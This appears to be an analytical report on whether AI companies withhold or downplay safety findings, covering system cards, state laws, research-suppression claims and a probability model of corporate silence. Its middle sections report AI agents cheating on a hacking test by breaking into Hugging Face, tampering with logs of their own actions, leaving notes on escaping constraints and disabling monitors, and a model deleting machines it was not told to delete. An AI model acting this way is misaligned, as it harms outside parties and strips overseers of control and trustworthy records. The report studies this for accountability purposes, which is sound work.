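| Softening | Describe a 12% failure rate in the released model as "occasional lapses" | The original figure or wording |
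| Contradiction | State that its tests found no failures | The original result, and proof that it concerned the same version and the same behaviour |

Outsiders seldom have the internal records needed to prove that a developer's safety report doesn't match what it found. Release dates can show that a report was late, but the company may have finished its tests late too. If a report never appears, the company may be hiding a bad result, or it may have good results that nobody wrote up, or no results at all.

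Comparing companies' system cards has the same limit. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *GPT-5.6* that OpenAI's cards lack a lot of what Anthropic puts in its own, but the difference doesn't show which tests OpenAI ran.

### Late and missing cards

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Google said it had tested the model and would publish a card once the model left the experimental stage. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card, saying it was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable. Fortune (2025) reported that by May both companies had been criticized for late or missing cards.

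Neither case shows that a company had a finding to hide. Google's explanation is weak, though, because the public could already use the experimental version, and people need to know about a model's faults while they are using it. OpenAI's explanation is better if GPT-4.1 added no new dangers, but readers had to take the company's word for that.

There is slightly more evidence about Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI launched in July 2025. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said soon afterwards that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI published the model card in August, so some results apparently existed for about a month before the public could read them. This meets the table's full definition of a delay, but it doesn't show that the results were worse than the card indicated.

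### GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Sam Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for handling dangerous models. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the extra safeguards that the framework requires at that level (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. Since January, a California law had required large developers to follow their published frameworks.

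OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the model's system card. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

Whoever is right about the wording, OpenAI did not conceal the main facts. It announced the high rating and explained in the card why it thought the extra safeguards were unnecessary. The Midas Project relied on those disclosures when it accused OpenAI of breaking a promise.

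OpenAI's finding about autonomy is more doubtful. The company said the model "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts agreed. But it has also said it has no definitive way to measure this ability, so the model may lack it or the tests may be too crude to detect it. The Midas Project noted that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. Readers could easily mistake OpenAI's statement for evidence of safety, although the risk was only partly studied.

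### GPT-5.6 and the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, covers Sol and two smaller models. It rates all three "High" for cybersecurity and describes their safeguards as the most robust OpenAI had built. The day before it was published, agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks by themselves) had begun the main phase of a cyberattack from inside one of OpenAI's own tests. The agents, which ran on Sol and an unreleased model, were trying to cheat on a hacking exam and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

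If OpenAI's account is accurate, it could not have reported the break-in on 9 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, recounts that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July, staff found the evidence on 20 July, and OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer on 17 July, which would have been strange if it already knew.

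The earlier warning signs are harder to assess. The activity that led to the attack began in May, and OpenAI has conceded that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have prompted a faster response. In a letter to OpenAI, the attorneys general of fifteen states quoted press reports that one agent had left notes on how to escape the company's constraints, and that in earlier tests staff had found monitoring systems disconnected (Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026)). If somebody responsible for the card had read such notes before 9 July and knew that Sol was involved, leaving them out was a serious omission. But the notes may have sat unread among thousands of files, in which case the failure was in OpenAI's monitoring.

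OpenAI did include some embarrassing behaviour in the card. In one example, Sol couldn't find the virtual machines a user had told it to delete, picked three others without asking, and may have destroyed unsaved work. This is weak evidence against the idea that OpenAI withheld all bad news about Sol from the public.

METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, investigated the attack at OpenAI's request and received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning. They found that around 700 agents had taken part and that some had tampered with logs of their own actions. But according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, OpenAI limited their investigation to the 18 days ending on 13 July. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated. The period excludes May, so their report can't show what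 OpenAI's staff knew when the company published the card.

The fifteen attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its records of the notes, any previous intrusions, and staff complaints about safeguards. Those records could settle whether OpenAI's safety reports match what it found internally. They might also explain an incident in May, when OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. The incident became public only when Reuters reported it.

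### Reports against the company's interest

Developers have also published findings that a company trying to hide bad news would have left out. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic disclosed that Apollo Research, an outside group, had tested an early version and advised against releasing it because of how often it schemed and deceived people. Anthropic attributed the problem largely to a fault it said it had since fixed, and released a later version.

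Readers could see both the warning and Anthropic's reason for going ahead, but the reason would have been more convincing if Apollo had also tested the final version. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* called the choice not to hire Apollo again strange, but argued that companies that admit no risks at all are far worse.

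Anthropic later corrected some test scores in the same card and listed the change in a log. It had already published the right scores in another document in August 2025. The public correction makes the error poor evidence that the company intended to mislead.

Anthropic also publishes risk reports that estimate how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers the part of the February 2026 report on the risks of AI automating AI research. METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its reassuring conclusion. In METR's view, a staff survey that Anthropic relied on provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Staff can sincerely believe a reassuring conclusion even when the evidence for it is thin.

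In its next report, on a model called Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It thought these were harmless with this model but showed too little care for a more capable one. One sentence slightly softened the report's account of risk, because its claim of an achievable path to keeping risks low could be taken to cover future models too. In response to an outside reader's complaint, Anthropic narrowed the claim to the specific failures it had found in Mythos Preview.

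In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from *misalignment* in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Misalignment is when a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. A news report carried by Webull adds that Anthropic had become less confident in its assessment of automated research because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in the models.

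Such admissions are not always proof of honesty, because some also help the company. A developer that warns about its own model's hacking skills is telling customers that the model is very capable. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) cites a journalist who made this point about OpenAI's warnings after the Hugging Face attack.

Anthropic also disclosed in its August report that, from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to the models and rate their replies. About 50,000 people had access through these platforms, and they generated roughly 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This disclosure is probably the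 best evidence of candour in any of these reports, because it embarrasses the company and has no promotional value.

For eleven months, anyone who read about the filters in Anthropic's publications would have thought them more complete than they were. This was an honest mistake if nobody at Anthropic had noticed the gap, but if some staff knew and the people writing the reports didn't, it was the same kind of organisational silence that delayed GM's recall.

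### What outsiders can check

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades developers twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies and uses evidence gathered up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas. Most of the evidence was public, such as model cards and test scores, and five of the companies also answered a survey. Seven experts graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades, with 4.3 (an A+) as the highest possible score.

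| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | D- |

Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and xAI all got a D for information sharing, although of the three, only xAI has published a safety framework.

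The grades help compare how much companies disclose, but they can't reveal a withheld finding, because the graders saw only public material and what companies told them. A company that published forty results and hid the worst one could score well. Two of the ten information-sharing indicators are whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, neither of which has much to do with whether its test results are accurate.

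In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination but only 15% the risk of misalignment. The researchers caution that a company may recognise a risk without disclosing it, or disclose one without doing much about it. Their sample also excludes several leading developers that are unlisted.

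METR saw much more of the internal evidence for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which non-public information METR could publish, but they had no right to approve the public report.

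METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very robust. About two months after the assessment ended, OpenAI's agents began the activity that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

METR acknowledges weaknesses in the arrangement. Any company could leave without METR telling the public, at any point before the company approved the use of its information. Readers therefore can't know whether a fifth company dropped out. If companies with the worst results were the most likely to leave, the remaining four would make the industry look safer than it was. METR flagged redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor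 particularly relevant, and it said that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its decisions.

An outsider who has seen the redacted parts of a safety report can tell readers whether they matter. Readers of an ordinary system card have no such check, but for a pilot risk report in 2025, Anthropic showed METR everything it had redacted and asked it to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate (Anthropic, 2025).

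### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the law at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a model, they must also report the results of their risk assessments, any outside evaluations and their safeguards, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. They can redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what they removed and why, and keep the unredacted versions for five years (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). An investigator could later compare the two versions for the evidence needed to prove an omission.

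The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review. But a catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A developer that hid a finding about loneliness or how its chatbot treats suicidal users would probably not break this part of the law, though it might break consumer protection laws like those the states are using against OpenAI.

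Some information goes only to the state. Developers must send California's emergency services office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, by default every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but the Hugging Face attack did not count as one. A state official said that it "did not meet the threshold", and KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. In August OpenAI, which had not supported the bill until the governor signed it, asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation.

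In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe the idea behind SB 53 as trusting companies to manage and disclose risks while giving the government power to check their claims. So far, the checking is the weaker part. According to the California State Assembly, legislators reduced opposition to the bill by removing a requirement that companies undergo independent audits starting in 2030. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August 2026 that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

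New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It is due to take effect in January 2027. Illinois has passed a comparable law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Developers can sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign the code's safety chapter agree to send regulators a detailed report on each of their most capable models, and to publish a summary if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Meta declined to sign. The Act itself also gives regulators more information than the public. Saeri and colleagues point out that its disclosure duties consist mainly of notices to individual users and technical documents for the authorities.

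Enforcement has so far consisted of investigations. Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in August 2026 (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). California opened a formal investigation the same month and served its own subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he was also looking closely at Anthropic (Cheng, 2026). His office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation into the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint.

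From January 2027, California officials must report on what they have learned from developers' incident reports and from whistleblowers (Kilpatrick Townsend, 2025). They will anonymise their own reports, so a reader who learns of a serious incident may be unable to tell which company's system card should have mentioned it.

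## Do AI companies hold back or cancel research with unwelcome conclusions?

System cards describe how a single model did in tests. AI developers also employ economists and social scientists to study wider questions, such as how many jobs AI will replace, and the laws on safety reports don't require developers to publish this work. Former staff of OpenAI and Google have accused both companies of holding some of it back. Outsiders haven't seen the disputed research, except for one Google paper that came out anyway, so the evidence is mostly what employees wrote to colleagues or told reporters.

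### OpenAI's economists

In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the harm AI might do to the economy. WIRED cited four people familiar with the matter, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Scrutiny Over Economic Research as Departures Highlight Publishing Limits*. At least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had recently resigned.

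One of them was Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025 and later joined the testing group METR. In his parting message to colleagues, recounted in eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". Afterwards Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote in an internal memo that OpenAI should build solutions to AI's problems as well as identify them. In reply to WIRED's report, OpenAI said its economists still publish rigorous analysis relevant to policy.

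The message and the memo are the best evidence in this dispute, because named people wrote them for colleagues who knew the facts. But neither, as reported, identifies a study that OpenAI refused to publish. The team's reporting line makes Cunningham's complaint more believable. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, the team's head, Aaron Chatterji, reported to Chris Lehane, who managed OpenAI's dealings with governments and the public. An economist in that position would very likely know which results were welcome without being told.

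Miles Brundage, who led a team that advised on OpenAI's readiness for very capable AI, had made a similar complaint under his own name a year earlier. When he resigned in October 2024, he wrote that so many people reviewed the company's publications that he found it hard to publish on everything he cared about. His remark supports the claim that review was heavy, but he didn't say reviewers objected to bad news in particular. OpenAI disbanded his team and moved its economists elsewhere in the company, according to Fortune (2024).

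There is fairly good evidence that OpenAI made publishing harder. The claim that the company has withheld findings about job losses is much less certain, because it rests on WIRED's unnamed sources and nobody has identified a particular result that was withheld.

### The studies OpenAI reportedly dropped

The journalist Jasmine Sun (2026) wrote in a New York Times essay, *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?*, that after Lehane joined in April 2024, he and his team "appeared to deprioritize" research that could produce unflattering results. She cited "multiple sources" but named none of them. The topics were AI's environmental impact, differences in ChatGPT use between men and women and between cities and the countryside, ChatGPT's influence on users' career decisions, and long-run economic forecasts.

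In an on-the-record response, Lehane told Sun that he wanted the economists on his team to inform public policy, not to do "niche" academic research. "We want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics," he said.

Sun also quoted an unnamed employee who had worked with Lehane. The employee said that whenever someone wrote a paper about a negative aspect of AI, Lehane would say that OpenAI wasn't going to release anything about a problem "until we have a solution for it".

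A project can lose priority before it starts, halfway through, or when only the writing is left, so the studies on Sun's list were probably declined or abandoned, but we can't tell which from her wording. The employee, by contrast, was talking about papers already written, which would make them withheld findings, but that claim comes from one person. In *AI Politics 13*, a commentary on the essay, Saunders wrote that Lehane had "killed or sidelined" the research, which is a stronger claim than Sun's.

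Sun explained in *notes on AI, labor, and China* that she worked on the essay for two and a half months and interviewed more than fifty people. Her account and WIRED's agree on the main point, and the remark about solutions closely resembles Kwon's memo. But the two reporters may have talked to some of the same people, which would make their agreement weaker evidence.

Lehane's answer is a reasonable defence of dropping some of these topics. Even Saunders, who is very critical of OpenAI, thinks long-run forecasts about such a young technology may be premature. Lehane's answer is weaker for environmental impact. Saunders points out that American towns and states have been using consultants' projections and utility filings to argue over data centres, and OpenAI's own figures would have been highly applied research.

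OpenAI has also published on at least one of the topics, the gender gap. In September 2025 it presented *How People Are Using ChatGPT*, written with the economist David Deming, and described it as the largest study of consumer use so far. The study found that the gap between men and women was shrinking. Sun's sources may have exaggerated, or OpenAI may have been willing to publish on the gender gap when the news was good.

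None of this is downplaying by the definition used here. Lehane focused OpenAI's economic message on new jobs and growth, but no internal finding that contradicts him has become public. The company has also warned the public about the economic risks. In April 2026 it published a policy paper that called for a public wealth fund and higher taxes on companies, partly because it expected AI to concentrate wealth in firms like itself.

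### What OpenAI has published since

OpenAI has kept publishing economic research since WIRED's report. Its OpenAI Signals website lets anyone download data on where people use ChatGPT and how much of that use is for work. In April 2026 one of its labour economists gave a public talk on what usage data show about the job market (OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026)).

In August OpenAI released a report which found that firms using more AI did not have higher revenue per employee, an unwelcome result for a company that sells AI to businesses. Fortune (2026) called this finding "buried" in the research, and noted that OpenAI had paid two of the five authors, who were academics. Still, OpenAI did publish the finding, so it does not hold back every unwelcome result.

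In June 2026 OpenAI also launched an Economic Research Exchange for outside economists. By August it had chosen 14 projects, according to its list of collaborators. Each gets $25,000, plus $7,500 a month for a research assistant, and access to data on how people use OpenAI's products, but not to their conversations. The suggested topics include job displacement, who isn't benefiting from AI, and how AI affects students' career choices. These overlap with Sun's list. The environment isn't among the suggestions, although applicants could propose other topics.

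The terms in OpenAI's request for proposals leave the company some control over the research. Researchers design and analyze their studies independently, but they must show OpenAI their intermediate findings and submit any publication to an agreed review for accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". The first three are normal conditions for using a company's data, but "appropriate context" could mean almost anything. The terms don't specify whether OpenAI can block a paper or whether a researcher can publish over its objections. Each project needs to produce only one written output, which may be a memo, so a team could meet its obligations without publishing anything.

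It is too early to know how OpenAI will use this control, since even the quickest projects take two to six months. Critics also worry about small grants from AI companies. A Tech Policy Press article about OpenAI's grants for research on AI's harms argues that underfunded studies produce inconclusive results, which make the science look uncertain on questions where companies want it to look that way.

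### Publication review at Google

Google's best-known dispute of this kind was in 2020. Timnit Gebru, who co-led its team on the ethics of AI, had written a paper with colleagues and outside academics about the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* discusses the models' energy use, the prejudices they absorb from their training text, and how easily their fluent writing fools people. Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She set conditions for doing so and said she would arrange to leave if Google didn't meet them. Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately, but Gebru says Google fired her.

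Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had submitted the paper for internal review only a day before it was due, and that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. The paper still passed peer review at an academic conference and was published in March 2021. Reuters had reported in December 2020 that Google introduced an extra review for papers on sensitive topics that year, and had asked authors in at least three cases not to cast its technology in a negative light.

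Both sides agree that Google asked for the paper to be withdrawn, so the attempt to hold it back is better established than anything in the OpenAI dispute. Google's motive is still contested. The paper is also an odd example of a withheld finding because it mostly reviewed research that others had already published, and the attempt to withhold it failed.

In 2025, seven current and former scientists at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, told the Financial Times about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy around publishing research, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reports that "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months before publication, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper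 was worth publishing. DeepMind told the newspaper that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish and contribute to wider research.

Much of the research that AI companies hold back is withheld to protect trade secrets. One researcher could not imagine DeepMind releasing the transformer papers today. That Google research gave rivals the basic design for their chatbots. Delaying such a paper keeps a method from competitors but does not hide a danger from the public.

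Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* also reports a more serious claim from the scientists, that DeepMind held back work in which Google's own models performed worse, along with work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. If that is right, DeepMind has withheld findings, but the sources are unnamed and the reports don't identify the papers. Poor performance also isn't always a risk. For example, the public doesn't need a warning if Google's model is slightly worse than a rival's at chess. The papers about OpenAI are hard to explain as a simple cover-up, since a company that wanted only to hide its own faults would have been glad to publish a rival's. DeepMind's reviewers may have been trying to avoid trouble of any sort.

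### What a count of papers can show

The AI Disclosures Project, a research group, looked for research gaps across the field. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 generative AI papers published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. With the help of an OpenAI model, they classified 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research.

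They then searched titles and abstracts for words associated with high-risk topics, such as medicine, misinformation and persuasion. They divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions so that a company didn't get full credit for a paper it had only helped with. By this measure, 67 of the companies' 1,527 papers (4%) dealt with a high-risk topic, compared with 217 of the universities' 3,578 (6%). Six company papers and sixteen university papers dealt with behavioural topics such as persuasion and sycophancy, and none covered addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots.

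Companies published such papers at a slightly lower rate than universities. If they had matched the universities' rate, they would have published about 26 more, across five companies and more than five years. Universities have no chatbot sales to protect, so fear of bad publicity can't explain why they also published so little. The universities may have lacked the data, which companies mostly keep to themselves.

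The count may also have missed some relevant work. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, where OpenAI discussed emotional attachment in 2024, and didn't collect papers from Meta's website. Their listed search terms for behavioural topics include "addictive" but not "loneliness" or "dependence", which both appear in the abstract of OpenAI's trial with the MIT Media Lab.

Even a perfect count of published papers wouldn't show why one is missing. Bellwick would have published nothing on loneliness whether it had never thought of the question, decided not to study it, abandoned a study or withheld the results. Strauss and colleagues write that commercial incentives may keep companies from "thoroughly researching or publicizing" findings that could hurt their products. Their data can't show whether companies didn't do the research or didn't publicize it, so we can't assign the gaps they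 found to any one of the five patterns.

Changes over time are a little more informative. The researchers found some evidence that both companies and universities published less in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. The fall at DeepMind fits the Financial Times' account, but DeepMind was also shifting from research to building a product, Gemini, and its scientists may have had less time to write.

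### Innocent reasons for not publishing

Some research is dangerous to publish. If staff discover how to make a chatbot explain nerve gas, they should fix the fault before they describe it. The rule that the unnamed employee attributed to Lehane, of waiting until there is a solution, would be sensible here, because publication could help attackers and the company can make the repair itself. Those reasons don't apply to forecasts of job losses. A forecast of unemployment doesn't directly put anybody out of work, and the likely remedies, such as retraining and tax changes, are mostly up to governments, which would need the forecast in order to act. A company that applied the rule to economic research could therefore delay a paper forever.

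Competition is a good explanation for DeepMind's embargo. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* describes companies in general withholding research they might once have shared. Competition could also explain some of OpenAI's reluctance about environmental research, since rivals might be able to work out what an answer costs to produce from the energy it uses. It is a less convincing explanation for the studies of who uses ChatGPT, because OpenAI already shares a lot of data on that.

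OpenAI may also have thought some of the results too weak to publish, and an outsider can't rule that out without seeing the work. But according to Gizmodo, OpenAI's economists had recently reported that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day, which is also difficult to measure. If OpenAI's reviewers were stricter about estimates of jobs lost than of time saved, weakness was not their real objection, but their comments aren't public, so outsiders can't check.

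Publishing also takes time and money. Somebody has to write the paper, remove personal data, satisfy the lawyers and answer journalists, and a famous company has more of this to do than an obscure one. Lehane's complaint about niche research is partly about how to spend limited staff time. But money seems unlikely to have been the main obstacle. Fourteen Exchange projects, each lasting a full year, would cost OpenAI about $1.6 million in grants and assistants, which is very little for a company of its size.

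Anthropic has much the same to lose from publishing bad news, but Sun found its researchers less afraid to do it. In January 2026, the company reported that a small but growing share of users let its chatbot make important personal decisions for them, and that these users often regretted it. Saunders cautions that Anthropic's reputation rests partly on publishing results like this, so it may gain more from candour than OpenAI would.

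A company that publishes less may also lose staff. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers at Zeki, which tracks where AI specialists work, think DeepMind's tighter publishing rules may have made it less attractive to scientists. A quarter of the researchers and senior engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic. They may have gone for better pay or more interesting work, and Zeki's evidence that the rules played a part is mainly that DeepMind introduced them at about the same time as the departures.

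## How could an outsider tell an unstudied risk from a withheld finding?

If a parent searches the website of Bellwick, the invented chatbot company, for a study of loneliness and finds none, they can't tell whether the company never did one or kept it private. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think that withholding internal research may be the least detectable way for an industry to delay evidence against it. They add that technology companies' scientists generally work under non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish, so we can't infer much from their silence.

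Silence is also very common. Saeri and colleagues found that 32 of the world's 100 largest listed companies did not publicly acknowledge any AI risk, and they estimate that 62% of the largest thousand did not. Their emails inviting companies to correct errors or send missing documents reached 173 companies, and 16 responded. It is unlikely that most of the others were withholding a report.

Some commentators read silence as concealment. In an article on AI and mental health, Tech Policy Press blames the public's ignorance in no small part on the "intentional opacity" of big technology companies. That criticism may be fair when companies refuse to share their data, but it doesn't show whether their own staff have studied the risks.

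### Apples in a closed box

Two economists argued in 1981 that silence need not be ambiguous. One of them, Grossman (1981), imagines a seller with a closed box of 0 to 100 apples in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*. The seller knows the number and may keep quiet, but he may not lie. If the box held three apples, he could say "at least three" and get a better price than by staying quiet. A buyer who hears nothing can therefore conclude that the box is empty. By the same reasoning, a seller who promises "at least six" must have exactly six, because with seven he would have promised "at least seven".

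*Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes a process economists call "unraveling". The sellers with the best news disclose it first. Those with the next-best news then have to disclose theirs, or buyers will assume it is worse than it is, and so on until everyone has disclosed.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about his product. His buyers adopt "extreme skepticism" and assume that he withholds only very unfavourable facts. If buyers have time for only a few facts, the salesman reports his most favourable ones, and the buyers assume that the rest are no better than the least favourable one he reports. An outsider can sensibly make the same assumption about a company that has published six favourable studies of its chatbot out of a possible twenty.

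The argument implies that Bellwick is hiding bad news about loneliness, since it would have published good news, but only if the company has studied the question. Grossman's seller discloses the truth "when he knows it", and Milgrom pointed out that his buyers can in effect check the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested a way to relax that assumption but didn't pursue it. Both economists also assume that buyers can easily check whatever the seller discloses, which is true of apples but not of a six-month study of people's feelings.

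Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, considered managers who may have no information and can't prove that they have none. Outsiders then can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news, so they hold silence only partly against the company, as in Polinsky and Shavell's model. This lets a manager with bad news conceal it by staying silent.

Suppose we change Grossman's example so that every number of apples from 0 to 100 is equally likely and half the sellers have never looked in the box. A seller who has looked does best to keep quiet if he has fewer than about 41 apples, because buyers who hear nothing will pay for about 41. If 95% of sellers have looked, the cut-off falls to about 18. It falls to zero, as in Grossman's version, only when buyers are certain that every seller has looked.

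A company may also keep quiet because it can't predict how people will react, which is the subject of the CLS Blue Sky Blog article. If Bellwick found that its typical user talks to the chatbot for two hours a night, the news might please its investors and alarm parents.

### How likely is a withheld finding?

Dye's point leads to a rough calculation. Let *q* be the chance that Bellwick has studied the risk, and *h* the chance that such a study gives a result Bellwick would withhold. (In Polinsky and Shavell's formula, described earlier, *q* meant something else: the share of silent companies that had never done a study.)

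Bellwick will be silent if it never did the study, which has a probability of 1 − q, or if it did the study and disliked the result, which has a probability of q × h. Otherwise it publishes. So if Bellwick is silent:

chance of a withheld finding = qh ÷ (1 − q + qh)

Suppose half of 100 companies like Bellwick have studied the risk (q = 0.5), and one study in five gives a result the company would withhold (h = 0.2). Then 50 companies have nothing to publish, 40 publish good news and 10 withhold bad news. Of the 60 silent companies, 10 (17%) have a withheld finding.

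Now suppose that 95 of the 100 companies have studied the risk. The other five have nothing to publish, 76 publish their findings and 19 withhold them, so 19 of the 24 silent companies (79%) are withholding a finding. Bad findings are no more likely than before, and the companies are no less honest. The only difference is that an outsider can be more confident that a silent company has studied the risk.

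An outsider usually has other evidence besides a company's silence. Suppose that a senior researcher resigns in protest at 30% of the companies that are withholding a finding, and at 5% of the silent companies that never did a study. Such a resignation is then six times as likely at a company that is withholding a finding. In the first example, we would expect resignations at 3 of the 10 companies withholding a finding and at 2.5 of the 50 that never did a study. If all we know about Bellwick is that it is silent and has had such a resignation, the chance that it is withholding a finding is 3 ÷ 5.5, or about 55%.

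The general method is to multiply the odds. Before the resignation, the odds that the company was withholding a finding were 10 to 50, or 0.2. Multiplying by six gives 1.2, and 1.2 ÷ 2.2 is 55% again. The multiplier depends on how much more common such resignations are at companies withholding findings than at innocent ones, not on how dramatic the resignation is. If one in five innocent companies also lost a senior researcher this way, the resignation would raise the chance only from 17% to 23%. Under the original rates, if nobody resigns, the chance falls only to 13%, because most companies that withhold findings don't have a resignation either.

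A second sign of the same strength would raise the probability from 55% to 88%, but only if it were independent of the first. A resignation, a newspaper article about it and a senator's letter quoting the article count as one sign.

All these numbers are invented, and the formula depends on some generous assumptions. The worst is probably that companies publish every result they don't want to hide, when in reality they leave a lot of dull, harmless work unpublished. If they leave half of their good results unpublished, the 17% falls to 13% and the 79% falls to 31%, because 38 companies with harmless results join the 24 that were already silent. So even if we are nearly certain that a company has studied a risk, its silence isn't enough to show that it is hiding bad news. We also need some reason to think that it would have published good news.

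The formula also treats *h* as fixed, although in the apple example sellers hide less when buyers are more certain that the sellers have looked. Managers who expect bad news may also avoid a study, so the studies that get done could be the ones that seemed safe. And the formula groups declined and abandoned studies with questions nobody thought of. A researcher might resign over a declined or abandoned study as well as a withheld result, so her resignation could be strong evidence of a dispute about research but only weak evidence that the company withheld a result.

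Nobody knows *q* or *h* for a real company, but outsiders can make informed guesses. A company that employs psychologists and has published on a related question is more likely to have studied the risk than one with no such staff. Independent research gives some idea of what a study would find.

### Signs and their innocent causes

The table lists signs that outsiders might notice, the pattern that each fits best, and an innocent cause that would produce the same sign.

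| Sign | Pattern it fits best | Innocent cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody works on the risk, or the company cuts the team that did | Unstudied risk or declined study | The company is small, or another team took over the work | Whether it also cut teams with more welcome subjects |
| The company collects relevant data but never analyses them | Unstudied risk or declined study | Engineers collect the data for repairs, and nobody thought of the question | Whether it analyses the same data to increase sales |
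| A project ends abruptly | Abandoned study | A flawed method, a lost budget or a departing lead researcher | What the early results were, and who had seen them |
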